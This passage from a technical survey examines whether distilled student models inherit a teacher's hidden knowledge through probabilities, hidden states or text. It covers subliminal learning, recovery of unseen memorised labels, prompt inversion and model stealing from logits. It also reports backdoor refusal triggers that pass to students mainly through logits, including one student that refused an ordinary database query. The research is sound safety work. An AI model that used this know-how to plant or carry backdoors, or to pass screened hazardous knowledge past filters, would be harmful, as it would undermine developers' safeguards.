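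Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many samples a student needs if it can't do this and must learn each context separately. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The table gives the worst-case error for S contexts, A possible tokens and n samples, without constants or logarithms. The last column applies the formulas to 100 contexts and 1,000 tokens.

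| What the student gets with each sample | Error | Samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The token | √(SA / n) | 10 million |
| The token and its probability | SA / n | 1 million |
| The probabilities of all tokens | S / n | 1,000 |

An early OpenAI interface to GPT-3 returned the probability of each token the model generated, which corresponds to the middle row. With full probabilities, the formula no longer depends on vocabulary size, and the only remaining error comes from contexts absent from the student's training data.

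Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, compared training on sampled tokens with training on full probabilities for identical text. They made a teacher model favor a particular animal, such as cats, by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states, then had it write sequences of numbers. The student was the original model with a trainable vector in the same layers, and it trained only on those sequences. It recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences when trained to match the teacher's full probabilities. Training on just the sampled numbers recovered the vector much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

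A few hundred sequences therefore covered enough contexts, but the sampled numbers lacked precision. Drawing more samples from the same prompts helped as much as adding new prompts. Some parts of the vector barely affect which numbers the teacher writes, and a student that trains long enough to learn these faint effects also learns the sampling noise. But this student only had to find one vector in a copy of the teacher's base model, which is much easier than learning a body of facts.

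### Capacity and content

Full probabilities take up far more space than text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing Llama 3's probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes. That is 128,000 bytes per token, while the token itself fits in three bytes.

A signal can have room for hazardous knowledge without containing any. When the teacher processes a sentence about train timetables, it gives "fennel" some tiny probability at every position, but a control teacher that had never read about the moth would probably give it nearly the same one. Only a difference between the two teachers' probabilities can pass on the fact. After text screening, that difference may be large at only a few positions, and most of the 128,000 bytes will concern grammar, style and the subject of the sentence.

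Ordinary performance also seems to depend on only a small part of the information in the teacher's probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters on a few tokens per position, sampled from the teacher's probabilities. With about 12 different tokens per position, the student's average loss was 2.75, the same as with full probabilities, compared with 2.81 without a teacher. However, loss averaged over all text is a poor test for rare facts, because a student could learn or miss hundreds of them without a visible change in that average.

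Experiments give mixed results on what passes to the student. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination* (Luo et al., 2026) found that, in classification tasks, a teacher trained on the test data usually passed little of it on. The teacher passed on more when the student's training data differed more from the test data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, knowledge of a benchmark passed through both text and logits, but a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model refuse) passed mainly through logits.

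### Recovering labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (ICLR 2026) give the clearest demonstration that soft labels can contain facts missing from the training data. They trained teachers to memorise random labels, gave each student its teacher's soft labels for some of the examples, and tested the student on the rest.

Their simplest experiment used points on a plane, each with one of three random labels. A student trained on the plain labels of 60% of the points got about 30% of the others right, which is no better than guessing. A student trained on soft labels for the same points got about 50%. With 20 possible labels, the scores were 6% with plain labels and 66% with soft labels.

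The linear case shows how this is possible. Take a teacher with 1,000 weights that answers yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of 1,000 random numbers, and the teacher computes one logit:

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_1000 x_1000

The teacher answers "yes" if the logit z is positive and "no" otherwise. A model of this kind can memorise random answers to about twice as many questions as it has weights, so a teacher with 1,000 weights can memorise all 1,500 answers. The student gets the teacher's soft labels for 1,000 of these questions. If a soft label gives "yes" the probability p at T = 1, then z = log (p / (1 − p)). This gives the student 1,000 equations for 1,000 unknown weights, and because the questions are random, the equations have a single solution. By solving them, the student recovers the teacher's weights and can compute the other 500 answers.

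The same thing happens with two weights and three questions. Suppose the teacher's weights are 2 and −1 and the questions are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 3). The logits are 1, 3 and −1, so the answers are yes, yes and no. A student that receives the first two logits has two equations, w_1 + w_2 = 1 and w_1 − w_2 = 3. Their only solution is the weights 2 and −1, so the third answer must be no. A student that receives only the two yeses could learn the weights 1 and 0, which fit both answers but give yes on the third question.

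This works because a single set of teacher weights had to fit all 1,500 answers. Every answer influenced those weights, and every logit depends on all of them. The shared weights in a neural network therefore connect one context to another. Zhao and Zhu's theory has no such connection, so their student learns nothing about a context it hasn't seen.

Behrens and Zdeborová confirmed the calculation using a student with 1,600 weights. Once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 labels, 80% of the logits amounted to roughly one per weight, and a student that received them recovered at least 99% of the remaining labels. With fewer logits, it recovered only some of them.

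Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. Some students memorised the soft labels they received and did better than chance on the rest. Others improved slowly, then suddenly reached 100% on both sets, having found a way to reproduce the teacher's answer to any input. Students didn't have to be as large as the teacher. Among those that never fully matched it, smaller students generally recovered more.

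The researchers also tried a task with a rule, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. As the teacher, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and stopped before it learned the rule. At a temperature of 10, students given enough soft labels correctly answered all the sums that the teacher had memorised but they had not seen. On sums that neither model had trained on, they did as badly as the teacher. The soft labels passed on the teacher's memorised answers and kept the students from learning the rule themselves.

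### The test on GPT-2

Behrens and Zdeborová used GPT-2 for the test closest to a modern language model. Each example was a sequence of three random numbers, such as "429_3507_345", paired with one of 1,000 random labels. The teacher memorised 6,000 of these examples, and the students received soft labels for 20%, 50% or 80% of them.

| Examples the student saw | Examples held back | Held-back labels recovered | Share recovered |
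|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 4,800 | about 1,020 | 21% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | about 1,570 | 52% |
| 4,800 | 1,200 | about 780 | 65% |

Guessing would get 0.1% right. A person who read every sequence and label in the student's training set would have found no trace of the recovered pairs. Some of the smaller networks recovered everything, but no GPT-2 student did.

The models were classifiers, with an output for each of the 1,000 labels instead of each token in a vocabulary. The teacher and student both started from a pre-trained GPT-2. Cloud and colleagues found that traits pass more easily between models with a common origin, so their shared starting point may explain part of the result. The effect doesn't require a common origin, though, because in the linear case the student gets the teacher's weights by solving equations, regardless of where it started.

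### Temperature and deleted entries

How much the student recovers depends heavily on the temperature. At T = 0.1, the teacher's target in the moth example would be 99.995% "leaves" and 0.005% "fennel", which is almost a plain label. At T = 20, it would be 22.7% "leaves", 21.6% "fennel" and 18.6% for each of the other three. The differences between these nearly uniform probabilities affect the student's training much more than they would at T = 0.1. At a very high temperature, the differences would be too small to use.

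Behrens and Zdeborová describe temperature as a setting that shifts the student between learning the labels and copying the teacher. In the addition task, students at T = 0.1 did equally well whichever teacher they had, and with enough examples they learned the rule that the early-stopped teachers had missed. The GPT-2 test used T = 20, so its percentages can't be applied to a developer who distils at T = 1.

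The researchers also deleted parts of the soft labels, using small networks with 100 classes. When a student would otherwise have matched the teacher completely, setting just the smallest of the 100 values to zero did serious damage, and setting 10 or 50 to zero did more. They suspect that a student given only the top few values may be unable to recover memorised labels. One reason could be that the student learns a false probability of zero instead of treating the value as missing, which distorts what it learns about the teacher.

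In another test, they removed one class's entry from the soft labels of all examples of other classes. The student then did badly on held-out examples of that class and almost normally on the others. When they instead removed every training example of the class but left its entries in the other soft labels, the student still recognised most of the class's held-out examples. Hinton and colleagues' student had similarly recognised handwritten 3s without training on any.

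If teacher and student start from identical weights, the student can learn a task by copying teacher outputs unrelated to it. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses one such experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it several extra outputs that played no part in its training. They then trained the student to copy those extra outputs, using only random noise as input. The student never received a digit image, a label or any of the teacher's logits for the ten digits, yet it learned to recognise digits better than chance.

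### How far random labels resemble hazardous knowledge

Behrens and Zdeborová present their work as a proof of concept. They used artificial data and mostly very small models. They did not study how training choices such as regularisation affect the leak, or teachers that learn general patterns and isolated facts together, as language models do. They say it is unclear whether their thresholds apply to deeper networks.

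The students in those experiments also had an advantage that a filtered language model might lack, because they trained on examples from the same memorised set as the ones they had to recover. In the moth example, the equivalent would be a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for hundreds of other facts about imaginary insects. If a developer removes the whole subject, the remaining text may not activate the parts of the teacher that contain the fact. If the developer removes only the most dangerous documents and keeps the rest of virology, the student's situation is closer to the experiments.

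Unlike random labels, facts about virology can partly be inferred from one another, so they may be easier to pass on.

### From probabilities to the final hidden state

A model computes its logits from the last hidden state, a vector h whose length D is the model's hidden width. Each token i has its own vector w_i, and its logit is the product w_i · h. The output matrix is the list of all these token vectors. Taking logarithms of the softmax at T = 1 gives

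log P_i = w_i · h − log Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when one subtracts the equation for some reference token r:

log P_i − log P_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

This is a linear equation in which only h is unknown. D tokens besides the reference give D equations in D unknowns, which have a single solution unless some of the equations are redundant. Anyone with the output matrix and the full probabilities can therefore calculate the final hidden state.

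Suppose the moth teacher has a hidden width of two and uses the vector (1, 0) for "leaves", (0, 1) for "fennel" and (0, 0) for the other plants. The natural logarithm of 70.3 / 1.3 is about 4 and that of 25.9 / 1.3 is about 3, so the hidden state is about (4, 3).

In real models the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width, D. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states that the full table of logits, with one row per context and one column per token, therefore has rank at most D. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. About 4,600 probabilities should be enough to work out its hidden state, up to a linear transformation. In practice, they used 100 more tokens than the minimum because some token vectors are nearly redundant.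 Even if the output matrix is not public, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows how an outsider who can see the full logits can find the hidden width and recover the matrix.

Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct prompts it could not see from these compressed probabilities, taken at each step of the answer. On a set of coding requests to Llama 2 Chat, it reproduced 60% of the prompts word for word, compared with 17% for an earlier method that relied on the text of the answers. The probabilities can therefore contain a lot of information that a reader of the answer would miss. However, the prompt was part of the context, so this result does not show that facts stored in the weights leak equally well.

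In principle, a student gets the same information from matching the teacher's last hidden state as from matching its full logits. It gets less from matching only the top few tokens. For example, if the hidden state has 2,560 dimensions and the student gets 128 probabilities, it has 127 equations for 2,560 unknowns.

Matching probabilities and matching hidden states may still teach the student different things, because their losses weight errors differently. The squared distance counts errors equally in every direction of the hidden state, while the KL loss barely changes when an error leaves the probabilities almost the same. In the number-sequence experiment by Chen and colleagues, a student trained for 10,000 steps to match full probabilities recovered 99% of the teacher's vector in the directions that affect the output most, but only 77% in those that affect it least. Hidden-state distillation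 might pass on these low-effect directions sooner.

### What earlier layers can hold

The last hidden state is used mainly to predict the next token, so it can omit things the model computed in earlier layers. For example, if the teacher reads "Velmora caterpillars are small", the likely next tokens after "caterpillars" are verbs, and "fennel" has a negligible probability. An earlier layer may already have retrieved the fact that the caterpillars eat fennel, which would be useful if food came up later in the sentence. A student that matches that layer would receive a trace of this fact, even though the logits at that position barely show it.

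*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain answers that the model fails to give. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to answer multiple-choice questions using the hidden states of all 28 layers of a Qwen model. On algebra problems, the probe got 50.3% right and the model itself got 44.7%. On a broad test of academic subjects, the scores were 73.5% and 71.4%. But the probe was trained on correct answers, so it may have learned something about the task that the model didn't know. Fine-tuning the model on the same algebra training set raised its own score to 52.3%.

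In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and compared methods for ranking the correct answer higher. A probe on the hidden states ranked more pairs correctly than any method based on the models' probabilities, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

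For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called B58. It gave "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero, but the probe ranked that answer first. Sampled text would be very unlikely to contain such a fact, and a student that matched Gemma's probabilities would learn to prefer BMW.

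This result is weaker evidence of leakage than it first appears, because the probe read the hidden states after the model had processed the question and a proposed answer. The model could recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct, but its hidden states may not have contained the name beforehand. For the same leak to occur in distillation, the teacher would have to process text that includes the correct answer, which a hazard classifier could screen first. Text with a wrong answer might pass the classifier, though. If a harmless-looking document says that Velmora caterpillars eat clover, the teacher's hidden states may encode that this is false. The student could then learn to rule out clover, but would still not know that the caterpillars eat fennel.

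### What hidden-state distillation has transferred so far

There is little direct evidence from language models, and most of it concerns general ability. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) describe *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* as the first open study of hidden layer distillation in pre-training models that predict the next token. Most earlier work used encoders, which analyse text but don't generate it. Guigon and colleagues used a teacher with 3.4 billion parameters and students with 123 million and 735 million. They trained the students to match a hidden state from the middle of the teacher, either before or during logit distillation, and gave every method the same amount of computation.

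Matching hidden states made little difference. The larger student's best average loss was 2.639 without a teacher, 2.609 with logit distillation, and 2.607 with hidden-state matching followed by logit distillation. Matching hidden states first gave a small improvement in every setting tested, mostly where logit distillation worked poorly, but it did not consistently improve results on tests of reading and common sense. The researchers suggest that early matching gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. They used only one of the teacher's 34 layers, so matching more could have a larger effect.

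Their experiment also shows that a signal can carry far more than a student learns from it. The teacher's last hidden state has 2,560 numbers at each position, so 1.3 million positions would provide as many numbers as the teacher has weights. With the 128 logits per position that the researchers stored, it would take about 27 million positions. The larger students trained on up to 168 billion tokens, which would have been far more than enough to copy the teacher if its outputs were linear in its weights. However, the best student's loss remained well above the teacher's 2.397. A deep network's outputs are not linear in its weights, and a student a fifth of the teacher's size is too small to hold a full copy.

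Two smaller comparisons gave conflicting results on whether matching hidden states helps the student. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), students that matched both hidden states and logits scored 2 to 3% higher on a common-sense test than students that matched logits alone. The researchers had built these students from the teacher's layers, which probably made its hidden states easy to copy. Brown and Russell used an unrelated student with 86 million parameters and found that matching hidden states beat matching logits by 0.8 and 5.1 percentage points on two tests, but did worse by 4.7 and 12.3 points on the other two.

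None of these experiments withheld knowledge from the student and then tested for it. The closest result is from *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, a workshop paper on small fully connected networks that had memorised random labels. Its students learned how similar the teacher's internal vectors were for different examples, and they too did better than chance at recovering labels they had never seen. This shows that internal vectors can pass on memorised facts in very small networks, but not how much a language model would leak this way.

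## Do students learn more of what a teacher knows from its probabilities than from its text?

A teacher's probabilities contain far more information than its text, but a student doesn't necessarily learn more from them. In 2026, three groups of researchers compared the two methods and got different results. Students reproduced slightly more of a teacher's memorised passages after training on its text than on its probabilities, and they did about equally well on exam questions with either method. But a hidden rule about when to refuse passed to students almost entirely through probabilities, and an arbitrary mathematical function didn't pass through text at all.

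### Passages the teacher can recite

Research on this subject began with privacy. Some researchers hoped that distillation would protect the people whose data trained the teacher, because the student never sees that data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, mostly on small models that classify pictures or records. For many examples, they could tell from the student whether the example had been in the teacher's training set nearly as easily as they could from the teacher itself. In one case, predictions for ten other pictures, only two of which showed birds, revealed with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a picture of a red parrot.

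*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) claims to be the first empirical study of whether a student language model also memorises the examples its teacher memorised. Also in 2025, Dankers and Raunak found that students trained on a teacher's translations typically inherited the teacher's memorisation.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues directly compared learning from a teacher's text with learning from its probabilities. They fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million web passages of 256 tokens each. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 50 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

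They then trained two students with 1.4 billion parameters. One learned to match the teacher's probabilities on the same million passages, at a temperature of 2. The other trained on text from the teacher. For each passage, the teacher received the first 50 tokens and wrote the remaining 206, again choosing the most probable token each time. A baseline model of the same size trained on the original passages without a teacher.

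| Model | Share of passages memorised | Passages memorised that the baseline had not memorised but the teacher had |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 1,955 |
| Baseline | 0.17% | none, by definition |
| Student trained on text | 0.07% | 50 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.07% | 18 |

Both students memorised less than half as much as the baseline, and they mostly memorised the same passages. But the student trained on text inherited 2.6% of the passages in the last column (50), while the student trained on probabilities inherited only 0.9% (18). If these counts vary as counts of rare events usually do, the standard error of the difference is about √(50 + 18), or 8 passages, so a gap of 32 is unlikely to be due to chance. The count of 18 pools three training runs, which can only have raised it.

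Borkar and colleagues attribute the students' low memorisation rates to their training targets. Ordinary training on text treats one token as correct at each position and raises its probability, even where a small model would otherwise be uncertain. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can remain uncertain. The researchers looked at 696 passages that the teacher and the baseline had memorised but this student had not. Both small models were uncertain about these passages, but only the baseline had learned to give them a high probability anyway.

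The same reasoning could explain why text passed on more of the passages the teacher had memorised. The teacher's most probable continuation of a memorised passage is the rest of that passage, so the student trained on text received an exact copy. Small amounts of uncertainty also make exact recitation much less likely. A model that picks the right token 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting 50 in a row (0.99⁵⁰), while at 95% the chance is 8%.

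This comparison is weak evidence about screening, because the memorised passages were in both students' training text, where a classifier could have found them. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to distilling from an unfiltered teacher on filtered text. The researchers removed the 706 passages that the student trained on probabilities had memorised, then distilled a new student on the remaining text. The teacher had memorised nearly all of the 706, but the new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706. The teacher's probabilities on other text therefore did not teach the new student to recite the removed passages. The student could still have picked up some of their content, which a test of exact wording would miss.

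Inheritance also varies between model families. Among the passages students memorised from probabilities, the share that only the teacher could have supplied was 2.5% for the Pythia student in the table, 13% for OLMo-2 students and 27% for Qwen-3 students. The comparison with text used Pythia models, so the result might differ for the other families.

### Exam questions

Mansurov and colleagues distilled on text unrelated to what the teacher had secretly learned. They used 3,000 number sequences and 3,000 answers to ordinary questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions. For each kind of text, one student trained on the teacher's text and another matched the teacher's probabilities for the top 1,000 tokens on the same text, at a temperature of 1. They repeated this with Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, using a student as large as the teacher and a smaller one in each family.

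The table shows the average over the four students. Its last row concerns a hidden trigger that makes the teacher refuse.

| Test | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Instructions, text | Instructions, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, correct answers | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct answers | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
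| Refusals when the trigger is present | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The GPQA teachers had trained on all 198 test questions and answered 57% and 65% of them correctly. The students started close to the 25% expected from guessing. The largest gain by any student was 6.6 points, or 13 questions. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.7 points if their errors are independent.

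Only the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, was also trained with a clean teacher as a control. The next table shows how many percentage points higher it scored with the teacher trained on the exam than with the clean one.

| Test | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Instructions, text | Instructions, probabilities | Standard error of each difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | about 4.5 |
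| ARC-Challenge | 8.9 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | about 2.1 |

The largest difference on GPQA is ten questions, barely more than its standard error. Accounting for both students having answered the same questions would lower the standard error, but probably not enough to show whether the difference is real. All four differences are positive, but they come from the same 198 questions, so they aren't four independent confirmations. The GPQA results are compatible with a small leak through every channel and also with no leak at all.

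The ARC results are much stronger for the Qwen students. ARC has 1,172 school science questions, and three of the four differences are more than three times their standard error. Training on text worked at least as well as training on probabilities. The apparent gap with number sequences (8.9 against 3.5 points) comes mostly from a difference in the control students' scores, since the students of the exam-trained teacher scored nearly the same (56.3% and 55.5%). However, each result comes from a single training run.

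The Gemma students' ARC scores rose or fell by less than a point. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger student was already too good to improve much. The teacher may also have had nothing to pass on, because its own score was 89.4% before training on ARC and 88.6% after.

It's unclear what the Qwen students learned. They can't have picked up memorised answers to the test, because their teacher had trained on separate ARC questions. That training raised the teacher's score by 6.9 points, less than the student's advantage in three of the four channels, and a student is unlikely to learn more science from its teacher than the teacher gained. But the teacher had also learned to answer each question with a single letter, the format used in the test. It may have passed on a better way of choosing between letters, which would most help a small model that often chose badly.

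### A hidden trigger

The last row of the first table comes from Mansurov and colleagues, who trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The most successful trigger was a set of common words, such as "name", "difference" and "many", scattered through the request. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests that contained it. After distillation on ordinary instructions, students trained on probabilities refused 57.5% of these requests on average, compared with 1.1% for students trained on text. Across all four triggers tested, the average rates were 31.0% and 1.3%. These gaps are far too large to be sampling error.

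The teacher's text contained little evidence of the rule because the full trigger was absent from the training requests. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 requests contain one of the trigger words, and the teacher starts a refusal with probability 0.2% on each of those requests. The text will contain about one refusal. A student trained on probabilities receives the 0.2% figure for all 600 requests and can learn that these words make a refusal slightly more likely. If several of the words appear together, their effects may add up.

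This can't be the whole explanation. The other triggers, the invented word "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers, would hardly ever appear in ordinary instructions, yet students trained on probabilities still refused about 22% of requests with one of these triggers. Perhaps they had learned to refuse when something looked out of place. One student declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not a valid keyword.

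The teachers always refused with the same sentence, but no student reproduced it, not even the one that refused 85.5% of the time. A test for exact wording, like the one used for the web passages, would therefore have found no leakage.

### An arbitrary function

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student could learn something it hadn't already learned and couldn't guess. They created a small neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. For example, it turns −4, −16, −3 and 25 into 5, 6, −3 and 3. They then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50,000 such examples until it could predict the network's outputs well.

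This teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every sample that contained a digit or a word from the prompt used to teach the function. They trained two copies of the original Qwen model on the remaining samples, one on the text and the other on the teacher's probabilities for its top 32 tokens at each position. From those top tokens, they also deleted any that contained digits, number words such as "seven", or words from the task, and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

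They measured success with R², the share of the variance in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a correct answer, ŷ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average of the correct answers. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts ȳ scores 0.

| Model | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the average answer | 0.00 | 5.46 |
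| Best linear formula | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student trained on text | 0.00 | 5.88 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The student was still off by nearly 4 on a typical number, and its R² of 0.38 is not the share of answers it got right. But it did better than the linear formula, even though the researchers had fitted the formula to the 50,000 correct examples and the student had never seen any of them. The original model, when prompted with 128 examples, did no better than always guessing the average answer, so the student's training had not simply brought out knowledge the model already had.

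The table shows the best of three random networks. With the other two, students trained on probabilities reached an R² of 0.21 and 0.25, slightly lower than the linear formulas did. Those students also learned something about the function, but much of it may have been the part a linear formula can describe.

The student trained on text learned only to answer with four whole numbers. All its answers had this format, compared with 0.1% of the original model's. Its training text contained no digits, so it must have learned even this format indirectly.

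The result for probabilities is more striking because of the token filter. Without one, a teacher's probabilities often reveal the hidden subject directly. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a small teacher that preferred bears had bear-related tokens among its ten most probable more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, even when the text mentioned no animals. Excluding these tokens from the training loss greatly reduced the transfer of this preference to the student but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues removed the obvious tokens from the start, so their student must have learned the function from small shifts in the probabilities of unrelated words.

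### Whether more text would be enough

A student trained on text might learn such things eventually. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, text and probabilities at first pushed the student in almost the same direction, and sampling noise harmed it only later. With 500 sequences, the student trained on text performed best after 100 updates. After 1,000 updates, its error was nearly three times that of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 sequences, it kept improving for 880 updates.

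Dubiński and colleagues also found that students needed more data to learn from text than from probabilities. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then distilled it into students using only number sequences. With probabilities, 90,000 sequences were enough for students to answer in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. With text, a student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. It needed 4.5 million sequences to reach 17.0%, and the rate had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training.

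The two runs also used different teachers and trained different sets of weights, so the fiftyfold difference in data is only a rough guide to the advantage of probabilities. Still, the result shows that text can pass on a hidden rule. The 3,000 samples in the refusal experiment may have been too few, so a developer with millions of samples can't assume text would be equally safe.

### A skill the student already has

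Text worked much better when the student already had some of the skill. The same Qwen model correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a list of words 27.3% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to 97.6% accuracy on this task and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out samples with words about counting letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers scored 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%, so the leakage fraction is about 0.25.

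The researchers then trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, in both the teacher and the student. This student reached 59.8%. They averaged these scores over three training runs and tested each model on 3,300 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They did not train a student on probabilities for this task, so it's unknown whether that would have worked better.

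A skill like this may pass more easily than the random function because the student needs only a modest change to use the skill more reliably, but has to learn the function from scratch. However, the best instruction the researchers wrote for the original model raised its score only to 29.8%, so training gave the student more than a hint to count carefully. Tang and Yang also found that skills passed more easily than facts, though in their case the student wrote the text itself.

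This gives developers a reason not to assume that text is safe just because it failed to pass on the random function. A student that knows a lot of permitted biology could get better at using it after training on a stronger teacher's harmless answers. No one has shown this for hazardous skills, but the answers that caused the improvement would contain nothing for a classifier to flag.

### Why the results differ

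Much of the disagreement comes from how each test measures learning. In the recitation test, a passage scores zero if one token in fifty is wrong. In the function test, R² rises as the student's answers get closer to the right ones, and in the refusal test the exact wording doesn't matter. If matching probabilities moves a student part of the way towards its teacher, the change will show up in the function and refusal tests but not in the recitation test.

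What the training text contains matters at least as much as whether the student learns from text or probabilities. When the teacher's text contains the material, the student can learn it directly, and a single clear target seems to help it memorize the exact words. When the text doesn't contain the material, the student can learn only from its small effect on the teacher's other predictions, which probabilities show far more precisely than samples do. A developer who screens the text is in the second situation, so the results on refusals and the random function are more relevant than those on recited passages.

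Those results also depend on how closely the two models are related. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, teachers and students started from identical weights. When the researchers trained a model from another family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained on the task directly. In the refusal experiment with ordinary instructions and common trigger words, students that shared their teacher's starting weights refused 69.0% and 85.5% of the time, while the smaller students refused 19.0% and 56.5%. The smaller models may also have had less capacity to learn the rule, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of starting weights. The Pythia students also differed from their teacher in size, and therefore in starting weights, which may be another reason they learned so few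 passages from it.

The gain on ARC doesn't fit this pattern well. Qwen3-0.6B and its larger teacher have different weights, yet number sequences alone improved the student's score. The gain also fits poorly with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which found that traits passed through unrelated data only when training was limited to a low-rank update, a restricted kind of change to the weights, whereas Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights.

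One possible explanation is that Alibaba distilled both Qwen models from larger Qwen teachers, so they may behave alike despite their different sizes. Another is that a general habit of answering multiple-choice questions may pass to a student more easily than a liking for owls. Repeating the experiment with several training runs and an unrelated student would show whether either explanation is right.

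### The conflict over temperature

Borkar and colleagues found that a higher temperature during distillation reduced the number of passages the student memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová found that a higher temperature helped students recover labels that the teacher had memorised and the students had never seen. These findings seem to conflict on whether a developer should raise the temperature to reduce leakage.

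If a student matched its teacher perfectly, the temperature would make no difference. Two models with equal probabilities at T = 2 have logits that differ only by a constant, so their probabilities are also equal at T = 1. Temperature matters because real students don't match their teachers perfectly, and it affects how heavily training penalizes different mistakes.

At a low temperature, the student learns little beyond the teacher's most probable token, which helps it recite passages from the training text. In the Pythia experiment, the student trained on text had nearly the same kind of target, because its teacher always wrote the most probable token. That student inherited more passages, which is consistent with the finding on temperature.

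A higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely tokens, whose probabilities help a student recover a missing label. Jagielski and colleagues tested for something closer to this than to recitation, looking for faint statistical signs that a teacher had trained on a particular picture. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut their attack's success rate to about a quarter at a fixed rate of false alarms. An earlier study had found that high temperatures protected privacy. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the temperatures in that study, which went up to 10, made the students less accurate, and that the students revealed less because they had not learned as much.

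The two findings therefore concern different risks. Raising the temperature may stop a student from reciting text in its training set, while lowering it may stop the student from learning material missing from that set. After text screening, the second risk matters more, which favours a low temperature. But the hidden refusal rule passed to students at an ordinary temperature of 1, and a much lower temperature discards the information that makes probabilities useful for training. None of these experiments varied the temperature for a language model trained on screened text, so they don't show how low a developer would need to set it.

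## Does a teacher that refuses still pass on what it knows?

Many teachers are finished assistants that refuse dangerous requests. This generally makes them safer to distil from when the student trains on sampled text, because a refusal contains no instructions, although the reasoning before it may. Refusals probably matter much less in logit distillation, because most of the text the teacher scores contains no request to refuse.

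### Refusing and not knowing

In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), two ordinary models refused 90.3% and 98.1% of a set of harmful requests but correctly answered 54.4% and 58.7% of WMDP's questions, where guessing would get 25%. A multiple-choice question about biology doesn't look like a request for help with a weapon, so it rarely triggers a refusal.

Refusal training sometimes damages a model's knowledge, but not always. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models trained to refuse both when they don't know the answer and when the request is unsafe. Models that learned the safety refusals first lost a good deal of general ability and factual accuracy, while models that learned them second kept both.

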